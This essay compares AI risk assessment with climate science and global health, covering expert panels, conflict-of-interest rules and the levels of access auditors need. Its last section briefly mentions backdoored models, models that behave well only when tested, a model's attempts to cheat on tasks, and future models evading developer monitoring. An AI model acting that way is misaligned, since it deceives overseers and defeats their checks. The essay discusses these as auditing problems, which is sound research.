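# AI Risk Assessment and the Limits of Lessons from Climate Science and Global Health

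## The problem of concentrated expertise and how to test a borrowed remedy

AI risk assessment means judging what harms AI systems could cause, how likely those harms are and how well safeguards against them work, whether for a single model or the whole field. Few people can do it well, and many of them work for a small number of companies in a small number of countries. Climate science and global health have had a similar concentration of expertise for decades and have tried several ways to reduce the resulting harm. Some of these remedies may work for AI, but others may depend on facts about climate science or medicine that have no counterpart in AI. Copying those without noticing the difference could produce an institution that looks respectable but achieves very little.

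Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is called open-weight. Otherwise, most outsiders have at best black-box access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, internal workings or training records. Evidence about risk comes largely from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations, and so do AI safety institutes. This is the usual name for government bodies that test advanced models or study their risks, though some have other official names.

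### What concentrated expertise does

Expertise in a field is concentrated when most of the people who can produce and judge its evidence, and most of their funding, are in a few places. Climate research on Africa is an example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for the UN since 1988, reports that only about 4% of the world's climate research funding has gone to research on Africa, and that most of that money went to institutions in Europe and the United States. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, puts the split for 1990 to 2020 at 78% for European and US institutions and 14.5% for African ones. Food systems, ecosystems and freshwater received most of the money, and subjects such as health and poverty received less. African researchers might have chosen the same subjects, but they controlled little of the funding. Egypt and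 Nigeria were especially underfunded for the size of their populations, according to the IPCC.

An older example comes from global health. In 1982 three German researchers reported that 26 of 433 Liberians whose blood they had tested carried antibodies to Ebola, and warned that staff in Liberian health centres might come across active cases. Two Liberian health officials and an American-based colleague found the paper more than thirty years later, while drafting a recovery plan during an Ebola epidemic that had by then killed 10,573 people in Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone. CIDRAP's *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then* reports that neither that paper nor three similar ones from 1986 had a Liberian co-author, that people in Liberia could not easily get hold of them, and that the three colleagues knew of no senior official in the health ministry who had heard of the results. The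 German team had doubts about how specific its test was, so some of the antibodies may not have been Ebola antibodies. But if the ministry had known of the result, it could at least have asked for a better test.

The two examples involve different harms. In the African climate case, the worry is accuracy, because a small group that chooses the questions can miss some and answer others wrongly. In Liberia, somebody had asked the question and published an answer. The failure there was one of capacity, a country's ability to act on a finding, which begins with knowing that the finding exists.

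A correct finding can still lack legitimacy if a government that is able to act on it distrusts the people who produced it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance, and that people with a range of perspectives must also have a real part in the work.

Distinguishing harms to accuracy, legitimacy and capacity is useful because a remedy can fix one without fixing the others. A Liberian co-author on the 1982 paper would have made the ministry more likely to hear of the result, but would not have given the country a laboratory to check it.

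### How the IPCC makes an assessment

An assessment panel is a body of experts that reviews existing research for governments instead of doing new research. The best known is the IPCC, which people who propose international bodies for AI often have in mind. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, call what it produces "knowledge about knowledge". The procedure is long, and several of its details depend on conditions that climate science happens to satisfy.

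An assessment starts with scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers (the Bureau) nominate people for a meeting that drafts an outline. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), the full Panel, made up of representatives of its member governments, then decides whether to produce a report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. Politics enters at this stage, before the report is written. *Governmental Approval*, an account of what states do in the process, describes opposition to the term "fossil fuel", because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main drivers of climate change.

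Governments and observer organisations then nominate people as authors, and the Bureau selects from those lists and may add others. The author group should cover the range of scientific views, include newcomers, aim at gender balance and have at least one member, normally two or more, from developing countries. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees after checking each for conflicts of interest. They come from 111 countries, and 51% are from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous round. Some concentration remains. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* counts 59 authors from the United Kingdom and 55 from the United States, together about one in six.

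The authors then read and synthesise the literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they may use reports from industry and governments if they check the quality themselves. They may also use unpublished material if they justify it and send a copy to the IPCC's support staff, who keep it available for any reviewer who asks. They may not use blogs or personal communications of results, so a test result that a company described to one author over the telephone would be excluded. The procedure depends on authors and reviewers having access to the same document, whether or not it has been published.

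Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then comment on the revised draft for at least eight weeks, with each government sending one combined set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments and that real disagreements appear in the text. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is final.

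The last step is approval, in which government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The IPCC expects the lead authors to be consulted so that the summary stays true to the chapters. The chapters get only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive and balanced but have not argued over each sentence. Bremer and Wagner regard this consensus among governments as arguably a bigger achievement than the reports' account of the science. But Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, which would mean giving up accuracy to gain legitimacy.

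A full assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years. Even a single special report takes years. Governments agreed the outline of the one on cities in the summer of 2024, nearly 100 authors were drafting it in 2025, and the IPCC (2025) planned to release it in March 2027. Authors also work to a cut-off date for literature. The IPCC's formal procedure for correcting errors in a finished report excludes anything scientists learned after that date, so new findings have to wait for the next report.

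### Six families of remedy

The IPCC's procedure combines more than one way of dealing with concentrated expertise, and global health has added others. They fall into six families:

- Balanced expert panels bring authors from many countries and schools of thought into one assessment, so that no single group decides what the evidence means.
- Open data and disclosure rules put evidence where outsiders can check it.
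- Conflict-of-interest rules make experts declare money or employment that could bias them, and keep them out of some roles.
- Training programmes increase the number of people outside the rich countries who can produce and judge evidence.
- Fair-partnership codes set terms for foreign teams that do research in poorer countries, for instance that they work with local co-authors and report the results back.
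- Bargains over access let a country that holds something researchers need, such as virus samples, ask for a share of the benefits in return.

### What an argument from analogy needs

Recommending any of these remedies for AI because it helped in climate science or health is an argument from analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of such arguments. A source system resembles a target system in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Here the source is climate science or global health, the target is AI risk assessment, and the further feature is that a given remedy reduces a given harm.

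The form is no guarantee of anything, since bad analogies have it as well as good ones. In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting the two systems side by side and sorting their features. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her simplest example, in which somebody wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. Earth and Moon are both spherical, which is a shared feature. Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, which is a difference. Earth has humans, and for the Moon this is the unknown. Hesse called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The same layout fits the present subject:

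| | Climate assessment | AI risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Many of the experts work in a few rich countries | Many of the experts work in a few rich countries |
| Different | Authors and reviewers can obtain the studies they assess | Companies keep much of the evidence to themselves |
| Unknown | Governments accept findings more readily when they take part in the drafting | ? |

Counting the rows to see whether likenesses outnumber differences fails because a likeness can be real yet have no bearing on the conclusion, while a single difference can be decisive. In an example the encyclopedia borrows from Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. The Moon could match Earth in twenty further respects,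 and people still couldn't live there unaided, because they need to breathe and it has no air.

Hesse therefore required a causal link, within the source, between the shared features and the one in question. She also required the target to have every essential feature of the source. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and on her account that analogy became unacceptable after they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks she was on the right track but objects that "essential" has no meaning until one knows what the analogy is for. Rectangles and boxes differ in many important ways, yet it is quite reasonable to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area, because a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter.

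Bartha's own account has two conditions. First, the source must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries across. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. In the geometrical case, one lists what the proof for rectangles uses and checks whether any of it is known to be missing in three dimensions, ignoring differences that the proof doesn't rely on.

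Some philosophers doubt that even this much general method is possible. John Norton holds that no formal scheme can justify an analogy, and that each one depends on particular facts about the systems compared. The dispute matters less for judging remedies than it might seem, since someone has to find out the facts about AI either way. On both views, a good analogy shows only that an untested idea is worth taking seriously.

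### The test

For a remedy, the connection Bartha asks for is the way the remedy reduces a harm. The features this depends on are its working conditions, meaning facts about a field without which the remedy does not work. A difference between climate science and AI matters only if it removes a working condition. For example, whether an expert will declare shares in a company may well depend on who employs the expert, but it does not depend on the fact that the atmosphere is a physical system and a language model is software.

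This gives four questions to put to any remedy:

1. What does the remedy do, and against which harm?
2. Which working condition does it need?
3. Does AI risk assessment meet that condition?
4. If not, can something else supply it?

The question about substitutes is not part of Bartha's account. People design institutions, so they can sometimes build a replacement for a missing condition, whereas nobody can change geometry to rescue a conjecture about boxes. If AI meets the condition, the remedy works unchanged. If it does not, the remedy works only if something else can stand in for the condition, and then only with changes. The result may differ for accuracy, legitimacy and capacity, so each needs a separate assessment.

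The opening question calls for evidence that the remedy did some good in its original field, because otherwise there is nothing to carry over. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine contributors to the IPCC, six of them based in Europe. They describe a body that won governments' agreement on the science while the gap between knowledge and action persisted or grew. Some scientists have called for abandoning the task as futile. The sample is small and skewed toward Europe, and a panel is hardly responsible for what governments decline to do. Still, expecting a similar panel for AI to produce action means expecting more than the IPCC has reliably delivered.

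### Travel support as a worked example

One modest remedy is to pay for experts from developing countries to attend a panel's meetings. IPCC authors are volunteers, and the European Union, according to its research database CORDIS, has funded the participation of experts whose governments could not afford to send them. Most of the money raised by the IPCC's own Trust Fund also supports participants from developing countries and economies in transition. Removing this cost barrier helps mainly with legitimacy, because more countries are represented, and to some extent with accuracy, because a wider group may spot a question that the usual participants have missed.

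The remedy can bring in more participants only if some qualified people are kept away by cost alone and donors are willing to pay for them. Donors are less dependable than they look. The IPCC (2026) reports that its fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, leaving 14.7 million in reserve. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* warns that the fund is likely to run out soon without more money or spending cuts. According to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told reporters that there should be enough to finish the reports planned through 2029 except in the worst cases. At the 2025 rate of loss the reserve would last nearly five years, which supports Skea's estimate, but the busiest part of the cycle is still to come and spending may well rise.

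There are also costs beyond airfares. For the seventh assessment, the Wellcome foundation is paying for 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition to assist the author teams. ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* lists stipends and equipment as well as travel, and mentions more than 5,000 applications.

AI meets the cost condition, since a researcher in Nairobi pays the same fare to a meeting about AI as to one about the climate. AI also now has its own expert assessments. These include the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, and the work of the UN AI Panel, which has 40 members and, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, will report every year. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*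 (2025). A July draft from the United Nations (2025) encouraged states, companies and foundations to support travel for participants from developing countries through voluntary, publicly disclosed contributions. Hesse lists as an unknown whether AI has as many applicants as those 5,000 climate scientists. But the UN panel needs only 40 people, and travel support should work for legitimacy without modification as long as somebody pays for it.

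Accuracy also requires that panel members can read the evidence. The IPCC's rules on sources ensure this in climate science. In AI, a panel member from Lusaka whose travel is funded can read what developers and independent researchers have published, and may well notice things others overlooked. But neither she nor a colleague from London whose university bought the ticket can read test results that a company has kept private. Travel support narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, but not the gap between company insiders and everyone else. Where evidence is unpublished, whether travel support improves accuracy therefore depends on whether some rule or agreement can make companies share it. Travel support also adds a little capacity because a few people go home better informed, which is worthwhile but not enough to staff a regulator.

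### Four differences

AI risk assessment differs from climate science and global health in four ways that could remove a condition a borrowed remedy needs to work. Pouget and colleagues point to private companies' large role in the science, their control of the data, and the speed of change. The fourth difference is the small number of countries involved.

- Many of the experts best placed to assess frontier models work for the companies that build them.
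- Much of the evidence depends on access to models that those companies control.
- Models, and what researchers know about them, change within months.
- Only a few countries are host countries, meaning countries where a frontier developer is based and whose governments can regulate it directly.

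## Experts employed by private firms, and rules on conflicts of interest

People who call AI expertise private may mean that companies employ the experts, fund the research, or own the results. All three are usually true at a frontier developer, so the differences rarely come up. They matter here because conflict-of-interest rules can address who employs and funds an expert but cannot make anyone hand over results.

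### Employer, funder and owner

An employer controls a scientist's salary, promotion and permission to speak in public. Someone whose pay depends on a model's commercial success may underestimate its risks, and outsiders may distrust that person's judgement even when it is fair.

A funder's influence begins when researchers choose their questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that heavy industry funding has skewed AI research toward commercial applications and away from AI's effects on society. A professor with a company grant can report every result honestly and still spend a decade on questions that suit the company.

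The owner of the results decides who else may see them. If the owner refuses to share them, nobody outside can check the work, even if the people who did it are honest. In a drug trial, for instance, the doctors may work for a university hospital while the manufacturer pays for the trial and holds the data.

Whether a developer is privately owned is a separate issue from whether outsiders can check its experts' claims. Suppose a government nationalises a frontier developer, keeps its staff on civil-service salaries, cancels their shares and classifies the models as state secrets. The experts no longer work for a private firm or have a financial stake in the result, but their careers still depend on the laboratory's success. A panel member from Lusaka can read no more of their test results than before, and perhaps less, since leaking a state secret is usually a crime. If a private company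 instead published its weights, training records and safety tests, it would still employ and pay its experts, but outsiders could check most of what they said.

| | Employer | Funder | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| University climate scientist with a public grant | University | Government | The scientist, who normally publishes |
| Hospital doctor running a company's drug trial | Hospital | Drug company | Often the drug company |
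| Scientist at a frontier developer | Company | Company | Company |
| Scientist at the secret state laboratory | State | State | State |

A declaration of financial interests would identify the doctor and the company scientist, but not the scientist at the state laboratory, whose results are just as hard to check.

### Where AI researchers work

The UN AI Panel's first report, published in July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), cites the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of statistics, for the finding that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. It adds that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety. The 91% figure is a poor guide to where the experts are, however, because each model counts once, however many people built it.

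*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 42% of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2011 but under 20% did in 2022, when over 70% went to industry. Those figures are now out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 62.75% of people who received AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 31.59% to academia.

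The Index's headline is that industry's share has stayed flat since 2022, but its own counts show otherwise. What stayed roughly flat was the number of new AI PhDs taking industry jobs, which was 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024. The number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Among graduates who went into industry, academia or government, industry's share therefore fell from 77% to 65%. (The 62.75% is lower because it also takes in people who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else.)

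This may not be the start of a return to the universities. The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose survey supplies the Index's figures, already has results for 2025, though they cover all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. Among the departments that reported every year, industry's share of US graduates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. CRA doesn't know where more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates went, so small changes in these shares mean little. Roughly two in three graduates with known jobs go to industry and one in three to academia.

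New graduates are only a small part of the workforce. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their employers. It finds that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or similar institution, so it includes independent non-profits, and the share working for companies is probably somewhat lower.

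These industry researchers accounted for about 32% of AI papers but 95% of AI patents. After a permanent move from academia to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained about six times as many patents. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that moves to top firms reduce the public literature by about 1,000 AI papers a year. An assessment panel reviews published research, so most of what it reviews comes from people outside industry. This helps the panel stay independent, but it also means the panel knows least about work done mainly by companies.

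University employment does not guarantee independence either. Akcigit and colleagues show that, from about 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs, and the employment records they used miss most consultancy contracts. Higher pay makes industry work attractive. In 2021, the top 1% earned $1.94 million a year in industry, compared with $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. A conflict-of-interest rule that requires experts to disclose only their main employer would miss all second jobs and consultancy contracts.

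### Building AI and understanding its risks

The number of AI researchers is a poor measure of how many people understand AI's risks. An engineer who can make a model write better code may know nothing about how its use by millions of people affects a labour market. A virologist who has never trained a model may be the better judge of whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. Expertise in building AI and expertise in its risks overlap most on questions about the model itself, such as whether it behaves differently when it is being tested.

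Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on risk in 37 countries. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and job losses to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk.

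Of the 272, 227 gave a type of employer:

| Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 44.9% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Company other than a frontier developer | 30 | 13.2% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Frontier developer | 9 | 4.0% |

This is very different from AI researchers as a whole, most of whom work in industry. But the geographic imbalance is familiar, since 79% of the 211 participants who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. So a panel can avoid depending on frontier developers and still depend just as much on rich countries.

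The 4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all risk experts who work for frontier developers, because the sample was not random. The team wrote to people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people volunteer. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by nomination, 163 took part, about one in five. Company researchers publish less, so a list built partly from publications will tend to miss them, and some may need their employer's permission to answer a survey. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

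The study establishes that it is possible to assemble more than 200 people with relevant experience while relying very little on frontier developers, but not that those people can judge a model none of them has examined.

A panel's membership could also affect its findings. The participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The participants assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Employees of those developers might well have agreed, but they would have been judging their own employers, and nine people could hardly have changed the result.

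The study also shows that employer, funder and owner can be different parties. Its core team worked at universities, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it. The bank reviewed the design but, according to the team, had no influence on the analysis. The data are public, so readers can redo the calculations, which is a better safeguard than an assurance from the bank.

### Private expertise in health and climate science

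AI differs less from the older fields than it seems to, because drug companies also employ many of the pharmacologists, toxicologists and statisticians who know most about a new medicine. These companies run many of the trials on which regulators base their decisions. Medicine can rely on company experts and trials because regulators have their own reviewers and can demand trial data before a product goes on sale.

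Private firms employed climate experts as well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, recorded between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had modelled many of these themselves and taken others from elsewhere. Supran and colleagues found that between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate when compared with later temperatures, depending on the method. The average projected warming was about 0.2 °C per decade, close to what happened. The projections were at least as good as those from academic and government models of the time.

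These scientists reached the right conclusions even though they worked for an oil company, but ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on those conclusions. Conflict-of-interest rules for individual experts would not have prevented this, because the company's management decided what to tell the public.

Expertise in health and climate science is therefore only partly public. But climate science had a public alternative to private expertise. An assessment in 1990 could have excluded every Exxon scientist and reached the same conclusion, because university and government researchers had their own models and anyone could measure carbon dioxide in the air. How much an AI assessment would lose by excluding company scientists depends on how much outsiders can find out for themselves.

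### The argument for conflict rules

Set out in steps, the case for conflict rules is this:

1. Experts with a stake in a finding are more likely to get it wrong, or others are more likely to disbelieve them.
2. Keeping those experts out, or limiting what they do, reduces this harm.
3. Enough disinterested experts remain to do the work well.
4. Conflict rules therefore make an assessment more accurate, more legitimate or both.

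The Exxon case shows that the opening premise is only a tendency. The part about disbelief is more likely to hold, because a government that dislikes a finding will look for a reason to reject it, and an author's industry salary is a convenient one.

Premise 2 depends on whether the people applying the rule can identify an expert's stake. Salaries and shares are easy to spot. Consultancy fees, free computing time and the hope of a job next year are harder, and an official from the secret state laboratory might have nothing to declare. Many of these people would still be eligible under a narrow definition of a stake, but a broad definition would exclude so many that Premise 3 becomes doubtful.

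Premise 3 is where AI might differ from climate science, depending on the task. A survey of the whole field would have enough experts to draw on. The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications for the 40 seats on its AI Panel, and the Delphi study's university participants alone could have filled those seats twice over. Assessing most of the 24 risks in that study requires knowledge of law, economics, security or medicine, which experts outside frontier developers also have.

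The situation is different when a panel must decide whether the safeguards on a particular unreleased model work, because hardly anyone outside the developer will have seen the relevant tests. If the panel excludes the developer's employees, its impartial members can only guess. But including an employee helps less than one might expect. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can tell the drafting group that a paragraph is wrong but may not be free to say why. The others must then take the word of the person with the strongest interest in the outcome. Disinterested members need evidence they can examine themselves, which rules about panel membership cannot provide.

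### Rules for tobacco, climate and AI

The strictest well-known rule is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It requires member states to protect their public health policies from the commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry. In guidelines adopted in 2008, the members explained that they consider the industry's interests impossible to reconcile with those of public health. Under the guidelines, governments should meet the industry only when strictly necessary and in the open, and should keep its employees off any committee that sets or carries out tobacco-control policy.

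People who propose copying the tobacco rule tend to overlook two details. The rule applies to policymaking, whereas a panel like the IPCC only assesses evidence. It also leaves governments access to what companies know, since under the same guidelines they should require the industry to provide information about its products and activities. Tobacco control can exclude people from the industry because researchers can buy cigarettes in a shop and study the health of smokers without the companies' help.

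The IPCC is much more permissive. Its 2011 policy treats an interest as a conflict if it could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions don't count as conflicts, and the IPCC deals with them by choosing author teams whose members have different views. A job in the fossil fuel industry doesn't automatically exclude someone either. Employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco were among the lead authors on the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. They worked in large teams, using published literature, and outside reviewers checked every chapter, so a biased author would have had to get a distorted sentence past many people who could look up the source.

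The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the UN AI Panel from large technology companies. But their resolution left open how the Panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. According to the United Nations, members of the AI Panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

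By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the Panel's 40 members hold their primary posts at large US technology firms. The number with company ties could be higher, since the count leaves out second jobs and firms based elsewhere. The Panel has at most two members of any one nationality, so at least two of the four must have been appointed as nationals of countries other than the United States. Balance between countries therefore gives no protection against company ties, since a member who adds to that balance may still work for an American company.

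Four members, a tenth of the UN AI Panel, can neither dictate its report nor veto it, because the panel says that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. They are more likely to influence it through drafting, since the person who knows a subject best usually writes the paragraph on it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object mainly to the lack of public disclosure. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

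Other institutions differ in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Readers must therefore trust the committee, though they can also check the work through the published drafts and review comments. A panel that kept its declarations confidential and did not publish drafts or review comments would require more trust than the IPCC does.

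### Exclusion, recusal, disclosure and consultation

There is a good case for making company scientists full members of a panel. They know how developers train and test models, and could stop a panel from publishing claims that practitioners know are outdated. Exxon's record shows that people can do sound work for an employer that would prefer a different answer. A company may also find it harder to dismiss a report that its own staff helped to write. In countries with few AI laboratories, the most experienced local researcher may work for a foreign company, so excluding company staff could also reduce the range of countries represented on the panel. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, on the OECD's site, says that AI assessments will need industry's participation, but that industry should not have undue influence over the findings.

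Excluding industry experts entirely, as is done with tobacco, seems too strict for AI. The tobacco rule is based on the view that the industry's interests and the public's cannot be reconciled, which is plausible for a product that kills people who use it as intended. An AI developer whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so its interests partly coincide with the public's. But participants in the Delphi study rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks, and users and the wider public as highly to extremely vulnerable. They also said that competition gives developers a reason to neglect precautions.

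Even a panel that excluded company employees would rely heavily on evidence from developers, which gives firms another way to influence it. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN AI Panel does this, despite warning about developers assessing themselves.

Recusal means that members leave discussions in which they have an interest. It works well when interests are narrow. A cardiologist with shares in one drug company can leave the discussion of that company's drug and take part in the rest. Recusal is harder with general-purpose AI, because the same few models come up in chapters on jobs, education, cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee of one developer also has an interest in what the report says about its competitors. If the four company employees on the UN AI Panel withdrew from every discussion that affected their employers' business, they might have little left to do, and the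 Panel would lose the knowledge for which the UN General Assembly appointed them. Recusal still makes sense for findings about a named company or model, and for any recommendation on what developers should have to reveal.

Disclosure is the easiest conflict-of-interest rule to carry over to AI because it takes little effort and excludes nobody, so it doesn't depend on a supply of disinterested experts. But its effect is limited. Readers can use a declaration to discount what an expert says, but they don't learn from it how much to discount, and disclosure doesn't change the expert's judgement. Tucker and colleagues therefore want published declarations combined with a standing conflicts committee, rules on recusal and balanced author teams. Publishing the declarations that members of the UN AI Panel already have to make would be a modest step that would mostly benefit the panel's legitimacy.

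In consultation without a vote, company scientists answer questions and comment on drafts, but people with no stake decide what to write. Of the four options, this one keeps the most knowledge for the least influence, and it looks like the best default for frontier developers' employees. The UN AI Panel can already do this, since its mandate allows it to consult outside experts informally. However, private conversations leave no record for readers to check. The panel could fix this by adopting the IPCC's practice of publishing review comments with the authors' replies. Company scientists would then have to object in writing and under their own names. If an objection rested on results that the company would not show, the authors could say so in their reply.

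Consulting company experts requires questioners who can tell a correct answer from a merely confident one. University researchers can mostly do this for questions about the general state of the field. For questions about a particular model's safeguards, the OECD site's article suggests that AI safety institutes could mediate between industry and an assessment panel, so public employees would do the technical questioning. The institutes would have to recruit from the same pool as the companies. Stanford HAI's figures show that about 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, or nine people, went into government.

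## Evidence that depends on access to private models, and rules on disclosure

A government that recruited enough people to question company scientists would still need to give them evidence to examine. What outsiders can learn about a frontier model depends on how much access its developer allows, and different questions about risk require different kinds of access.

### Levels of access

Most outsiders start with published documents. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", which describes the tests they ran and the results. A reader can see whether the company tested, for example, the model's ability to help with biological weapons, and whether the result supports the company's conclusion, but not whether the result is correct or whether the company left out a worse one.

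Black-box access lets outsiders run their own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being tested and works the same way whatever the system's internal design. Researchers can use it to show that a model gives dangerous instructions in response to cleverly worded requests, or that its safeguards fail more often in some languages than in others. Finding no problem proves much less, since nobody can try every input. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that black-box tests are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. They also note that a black-box auditor can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If those filters block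 most of the harmful outputs, a thief who takes the weights gets a more dangerous model than the one the auditor tested.

Auditors with access to a model's weights and internal workings, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access, can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of guessing at attacks. They can study activations, the numbers that pass through a model while it works. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to find out whether a dangerous ability it seemed to lack was dormant. Assessing the risk from stolen weights requires this kind of evidence, because a thief could fine-tune the model too. It may also help auditors assess models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions detectors that use a model's activations to predict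 whether it is being honest, but says that outsiders can assess these for closed models only if trusted organisations get deeper access.

Some questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether training rewarded deception or whether the company monitors every copy of a model that its staff are running. Answering them takes training records, conversations with staff and access to unreleased models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

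| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which risks did the developer test for? | Are the results correct and complete? |
| Black-box access | Does the model help with a given harmful request? | Does it have abilities or triggers that testers missed? |
| Weights and internal workings | What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | How did the developer train it, and on what data? |
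| Training records, staff and unreleased models | Are the developer's own tests and monitoring any good? | Did the developer show the evaluator everything? |

The types of access in these rows are not cumulative. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor who has the weights but no records cannot assess the training data, and one who has all the records but no access to the model cannot test it.

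Real evaluations often don't fit a single row of the table. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI let METR query the finished model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning, and see answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It also worried that future models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR concluded that no ordinary test before release could rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

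### How climate modellers share results

Climate science also relies on large, expensive models that few institutions can build. Outsiders can still check them, largely because of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme started in 1995. Modelling groups around the world run the same experiments, such as abruptly quadrupling the carbon dioxide in the simulated atmosphere or simulating the climate since 1850. They then convert the output to a common format and put it in a shared archive, where outside researchers can analyse it without a supercomputer or the modellers' permission.

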